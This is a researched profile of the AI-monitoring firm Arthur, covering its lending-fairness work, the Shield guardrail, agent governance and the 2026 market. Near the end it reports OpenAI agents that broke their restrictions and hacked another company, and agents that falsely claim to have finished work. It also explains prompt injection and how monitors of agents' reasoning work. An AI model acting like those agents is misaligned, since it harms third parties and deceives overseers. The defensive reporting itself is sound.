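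Dickerson and Hines gave a fuller answer in a paper with Elizabeth Kumar of Brown University. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) compared researchers' measures of fairness with US lending law. It noted that higher courts generally expect plaintiffs to compare approval rates among qualified applicants, not all applicants. The perfect model would do well on that comparison, so the law narrows the choice for American lenders but does not settle it. Regulators had issued no new guidance on whether or how lenders should use the research, and the paper suggested ways regulators could encourage fairer models. Part of its legal analysis is now out of date because it relied on the disparate impact test that the CFPB removed from Regulation B in July 2026.

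The same paper describes a more basic obstacle, which is that outside mortgages, Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking applicants about their race, religion or sex. Lenders may ask in order to test themselves for discrimination, if answering is voluntary, but few do. A credit card company may therefore lack the data to compare groups, however good its monitoring software. In some enforcement cases, the CFPB has estimated race statistically from people's surnames and where they live. A lender could do the same, but any errors would carry over into its measurement of bias.

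*The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews with people across the field, found that financial institutions still vary widely in how they test for discrimination and search for less discriminatory models. It also found that government examinations were their main reason for doing this work.

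## Leading Arthur since the arrival of large language models, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two months after Arthur announced it had raised $42 million to monitor machine learning models. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. In June 2023, Wenchel told Work-Bench that everything Arthur had worked on for three years had "changed radically overnight". He and his staff decided to scrap their plans and spent the next few weeks asking everyone they could find who was building with LLMs what problems they faced.

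Arthur's existing product did not suit LLMs well. A lender can eventually check a loan model's score against whether the borrower repaid, but an LLM's answer often has many acceptable versions and no later event to show whether it was wrong. A bad answer can also do harm as soon as a customer reads it, so a chart of last week's error rate comes too late to prevent that harm.

### Shield and its mistakes

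Arthur announced Arthur Shield on 4 May 2023 and began offering a trial version to selected customers. In its launch post, Arthur (2023) called Shield a "firewall", after the software that keeps unwanted traffic out of a network. The usual term now is guardrail, a check that can block or flag what goes into or comes out of a model. According to Arthur's *The First Firewall for LLMs*, Shield sat between the customer's application and the LLM and checked text at two points.

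Suppose a bank has an assistant on its website, and a customer asks whether the bank will refund a late fee:

1. The bank's application finds the relevant passages of its fee policy and adds them to the customer's question. Together they form the prompt.
2. Shield checks the prompt before the model receives it. It looks for private data and for attempts to make the model ignore its instructions. An attacker can also hide such an attempt in a document that the application retrieves, a technique known as prompt injection.
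3. If the prompt passes, it goes to the model, which writes an answer.
4. Shield checks the answer for private data, offensive language and hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a language model presents as fact. If the policy allows refunds for 30 days and the answer gives 60, this check should catch it.
5. The customer sees the answer if it passes. If not, the application can show a standard message instead. In *How to Detect Malicious or Compromised AI Agents*, Arthur (2026) described another option, which is to return the answer to the model with a request to correct it.

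These checks can block harmless text or let bad text through, and Arthur's release notes contain examples of both. *October 2025 Release Notes* (Shikarpur, 2025) lists a July update that reduced false alarms about personal data and improved the detection of hallucinations in numbered lists. It also lists an August fix for a check that had missed email addresses in a certain format.

Some of the errors were crude. According to *May 2026 Release Notes* (Nader, 2026), Arthur later cut the false-positive rate for people's names from 17.9% to zero by ignoring any supposed name that contained a digit. The software had presumably been mistaking things like order numbers for people. The zero must refer to Arthur's own test data, which the notes do not describe, and the new rule could miss a username such as "maria1987".

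Hallucinations are harder to detect because detecting them requires understanding the answer. Arthur's check uses a language model for this, so it can make the same kinds of mistakes as the model it is checking. It also compares the answer only with the documents supplied, so if the bank's policy document is out of date, a wrong answer that matches it will pass. There is no known independent measurement of how often Shield erred.

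Arthur called Shield the first firewall for LLMs. Help Net Security's *Arthur Shield tackles safety and performance issues in large language models* repeated much of the announcement but called Shield just "a firewall". NVIDIA had released NeMo Guardrails, free software that puts checks around a language model, nine days earlier. Arthur therefore did not invent such checks, though it may have been the first to sell them under the name "firewall for LLMs".

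### From Bench to the open-source engine

Companies also had to choose between language models. On 17 August 2023 Arthur (2023) introduced Arthur Bench, a free, open-source tool. A company could give several models the same tasks from its own business and compare their scores. In its launch post, Arthur pointed out that a cheaper model might do simple jobs equally well. That December it launched Arthur Chat, which let companies build chatbots that drew on their own data (SiliconANGLE, *Arthur Chat, a tool for generative AI chatbots*, 2023).

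The older monitoring business continued under the name Arthur Scope. Arthur's undated product page, *The Complete AI Performance Solution*, described Scope as tracking accuracy, data drift and bias in LLMs and older kinds of model. No launch announcement for Scope has been found.

Arthur released the open-source Arthur Engine on 31 March 2025, according to Gülen (2025) in *Arthur Engine is like a fire alarm for your AI models*. The engine combined guardrails with monitoring and ran on the customer's own systems, so private data did not have to leave them. Wenchel's reason for making tools free, according to Evil Martians' podcast page *Adam Wenchel, founder and CEO at Arthur*, is that everyone benefits if more companies get AI working in production. Arthur benefits too, since developers who use the free engine may later buy its commercial platform, a new version of which it released at the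 same time.

Arthur (2025) called its product the first open-source, real-time AI evaluation engine. NeMo Guardrails, which also checked text in real time, had by then been open source for nearly two years. Arthur's engine also covered traditional machine learning models, so the claim is plausible only if it means the first such engine to cover both those and language models.

### Finding and governing agents

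By then Arthur's customers were moving on to AI agents, systems that use a language model to complete tasks by taking actions, such as calling other software. An agent can send a customer a polite, accurate reply while copying the customer's file to the wrong place, so checking its replies is not enough. In the summer of 2025 Arthur added support for traces, which are step-by-step records of an agent's work, including the software it called and the documents it retrieved.

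On 17 December 2025, in *The Agent Explosion is Here*, Wenchel (2025) announced a platform for discovering and governing agents. It became available on the Google Cloud Marketplace in January 2026. Arthur told customers they could count the purchase towards what they had already committed to spend with Google.

An insurer's claims team might build an agent to read letters, look up policies and email customers without telling the security department. Arthur's *Trusting Production AI Agents* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview with Wenchel, lists several ways to find such an agent. Arthur's software can query the insurer's cloud services, inspect employees' computers, and read network traffic and application logs. The agent then appears in an inventory as unregistered. An administrator can register it and give it an owner, or silence the alert for 7 to 365 days.

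The insurer can then apply a policy, for example that no agent may email medical details. Arthur attaches the policy's rules to each agent the policy covers and checks every 24 hours whether the agent has followed them. Kelly complained in *Arthur AI Alternative* that Arthur's enforcement "lands after the fact". Kelly was promoting a rival product, but the criticism is fair for the daily check, which might reveal only that the agent emailed 200 people's details the day before. Arthur also offers guardrails that examine an action before the agent carries it out, and the insurer would need to put its most important rules there.

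The inventory also has limits. Arthur promises on its homepage, *Secure and Govern Every Agent*, to find every agent, wherever it runs, but in July 2026 it warned that an agent that sends out no data about its activity is "invisible". The original product may also have covered less than Wenchel's announcement suggested. He wrote that it scanned all of a customer's computing environments, but the May 2026 release notes still listed agent scanning among the additions and gave details only for Google Cloud.

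Wenchel called this platform the industry's first too. The claim is easier to defend because Arthur had chosen the category's name, "Agentic Discovery & Governance". But a month earlier, Microsoft had announced Agent 365, which includes a registry of a company's agents.

By late November 2026, Arthur advertised security, governance and cost control for agents on its homepage. One feature learns how each AI application normally behaves and sends an alert when the application does something unusual. This is close to the standard method in network security, where Wenchel worked before joining Capital One.

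### The last mile

Wenchel's main argument for buying such products is what he calls the "last mile problem". He said on the Evil Martians podcast in 2025 that a demonstration may work 90% of the time, but a system in production needs to be 99% reliable. The episode notes, *Adam Wenchel, CEO at Arthur AI, on building AI guardrails*, call the gap "make-or-break" for adoption.

Nine percentage points may not sound like much, but at 10,000 requests a day they are the difference between 1,000 failures and 100. The gap is wider for agents, which have to get several steps right in a row. If a task has ten steps and errors at each are independent, the chance of completing it without an error is:

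0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% when each step is 90% reliable

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% when each step is 99% reliable

Each step would have to be about 99.9% reliable for an agent to complete 99% of the tasks without an error. Real errors tend to cluster on the hardest tasks rather than occur independently, which leaves more of the other tasks error-free, and an agent can sometimes notice a mistake and try again. The 35% figure is therefore probably too pessimistic, but the basic point is still correct.

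Guardrails close only part of this gap. Suppose a guardrail catches 900 of the 1,000 bad answers. The other 100 reach customers, as they would with a 99% reliable model, but 900 customers still have no answer. If the guardrail also wrongly blocks 3% of the 9,000 good answers, another 270 customers have no answer, and the company needs staff or a second system to help 1,170 customers a day.

Cost can also hold back a reliable product. In an August 2026 interview, included in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026), Wenchel described a large e-commerce company whose customer service agent worked well and was popular. The company showed it to fewer than 5% of users because offering it to everyone would have cost about $400 million in tokens, the pieces of words by which AI companies charge for their models. The company was preparing a version on Qwen, a family of Chinese models that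 it could run itself, at a projected cost of $125 million. Wenchel did not name the company.

### Fewer developers?

On the same 2025 podcast, Wenchel predicted that within ten years companies would not need 50-person engineering teams, and that small groups of expert "code bot coaches" would guide AI systems that wrote the software.

The first part of that change, from writing code to supervising it, was well under way by August 2026. Wenchel told The Cognitive Revolution that the bottleneck in programming had moved from writing code to reviewing it. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, said on the programme that nobody on his research team wrote code directly any more. His team did have to be constantly vigilant, because agents convincingly claimed to have done work they had not. That supervision sounds much like coaching, but Wenchel also said that companies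 were letting agents review their own code to get past the bottleneck, which would reduce the need for coaches as well.

Evidence that teams are shrinking is weaker. Wenchel acknowledged in the same interview that there was little data on job losses from AI. He guessed that companies were cutting contracts with foreign call centres, but those jobs are in customer service, not programming. His forecast runs to about 2035, so it is too early to judge.

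### Rogue agents and wider dangers

In interviews, Wenchel mostly discusses the risks AI poses to a business and its customers. The topics listed for NVIDIA's *Explainable AI*, a podcast recorded in 2024, include bias, monitoring, cybersecurity and the future of work. An earlier interview with The Cognitive Revolution ended with the question of whether anyone can ever fully solve AI alignment and safety, but the published list of topics does not include his answer. In his known published remarks, he does not give a view on the largest dangers people fear from AI, such as a permanent loss of human control.

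He came closest in August 2026, when the hosts of *AI in the AM* asked him about a recent incident at OpenAI. According to PBS News Hour's *AI agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (2026), hundreds of the company's agents had broken their restrictions and hacked into another company without being told to. The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Wenchel said that leading AI companies often believe training alone can produce good behaviour. He argued that they also need independent oversight by people, other agents or both, and saw "no indication" that OpenAI had it in this case.

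Later evidence mostly supports him. According to a public account cited in MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), monitors that read the agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. These oversight tools existed, but OpenAI was not using them during the tests.

On the same programme, Gleave raised a problem with Wenchel's remedy. Attacks by agents can be too large for people to investigate, so defenders use agents too, and give more and more power to systems whose behaviour nobody can guarantee. Arthur is going in that direction, and in its review of 2025 it planned "Policy Agents" that would oversee other agents. Wenchel has not explained publicly how a customer would know that the overseer was reliable. Arthur estimates that oversight takes perhaps 5% to 10% of the budget for many applications, and costs nearly as much as the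 main work where mistakes are expensive.

Wenchel expects the problem to grow. He said that, of the failures he sees among customers, ordinary mistakes are declining, attacks are rare and roughly steady, and rogue behaviour is rising fastest. He is in a good position to know because Arthur has access to customers' records, but he gave no figures, and his company sells protection against these failures.

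### Wenchel and Arthur in 2026

In September 2026, AI Magazine named Wenchel as chief executive in a list of ten "ethical AI platforms" that ranked Arthur last. Its quotation from him nearly matches one in Arthur's December 2025 announcement, so the magazine may have relied on old company material. His August interview is better evidence that he was still in the job. No later source naming him as chief executive has been found, nor any report that he has left.

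Dickerson, Wenchel's co-founder and Arthur's former chief scientist, is now chief executive of Mozilla.ai, an AI company that the Mozilla Foundation started with $30 million. A career profile on the website Stackforce dates the move to March 2025 and lists him as a scientific adviser to Arthur afterwards. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in August that he hoped to raise money from investors in early 2026. AI Council's *2026 Talks* still lists him as chief executive. In March 2026, Arthur's *Our Team* listed Zach Fry as chief technology officer. Wenchel was the only one of the five founders on the page.

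The same page listed 17 people, eight of them in engineering. Arthur had 55 employees in September 2022. Some staff may be missing from the page, but the company has probably become much smaller. There is no record of whether it cut jobs, lost customers or needed fewer people.

In May 2023 Arthur (2023) named Humana and the US Department of Defense as customers, and claimed three of the five largest US banks without naming them. It is unclear how much these customers use the software. Arthur said that it monitored more than a billion tokens in 2025. If a typical question and answer come to 1,000 tokens, a billion tokens is a million exchanges, or about 2,700 a day across all its customers, compared with 10,000 a day for the single business in the last-mile example.

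Larger companies were buying Arthur's competitors in 2026. Cisco bought Galileo, which evaluates AI agents, in April. Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, later agreed to pay $915 million for Arize, according to TechTarget's *Dynatrace acquires Arize for AI agent development*. Arize was founded in 2020, after Arthur, and had 200 employees. The deal shows that monitoring AI can be a valuable business, but Arthur's worth can't be inferred from it because Arthur's revenue is not public.

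The purchases could also make it harder for Arthur to sell its software as an independent company. In a survey of 400 technology professionals by the research firm Omdia, cited by TechTarget, 49% considered it important to monitor AI on the same platform as their other systems. Arthur can send its alerts to other companies' monitoring tools, including Datadog and Splunk, so customers can keep the tools they already use. No record was found of a funding round since the $42 million raised in 2022, or of an announcement that Arthur is for sale.
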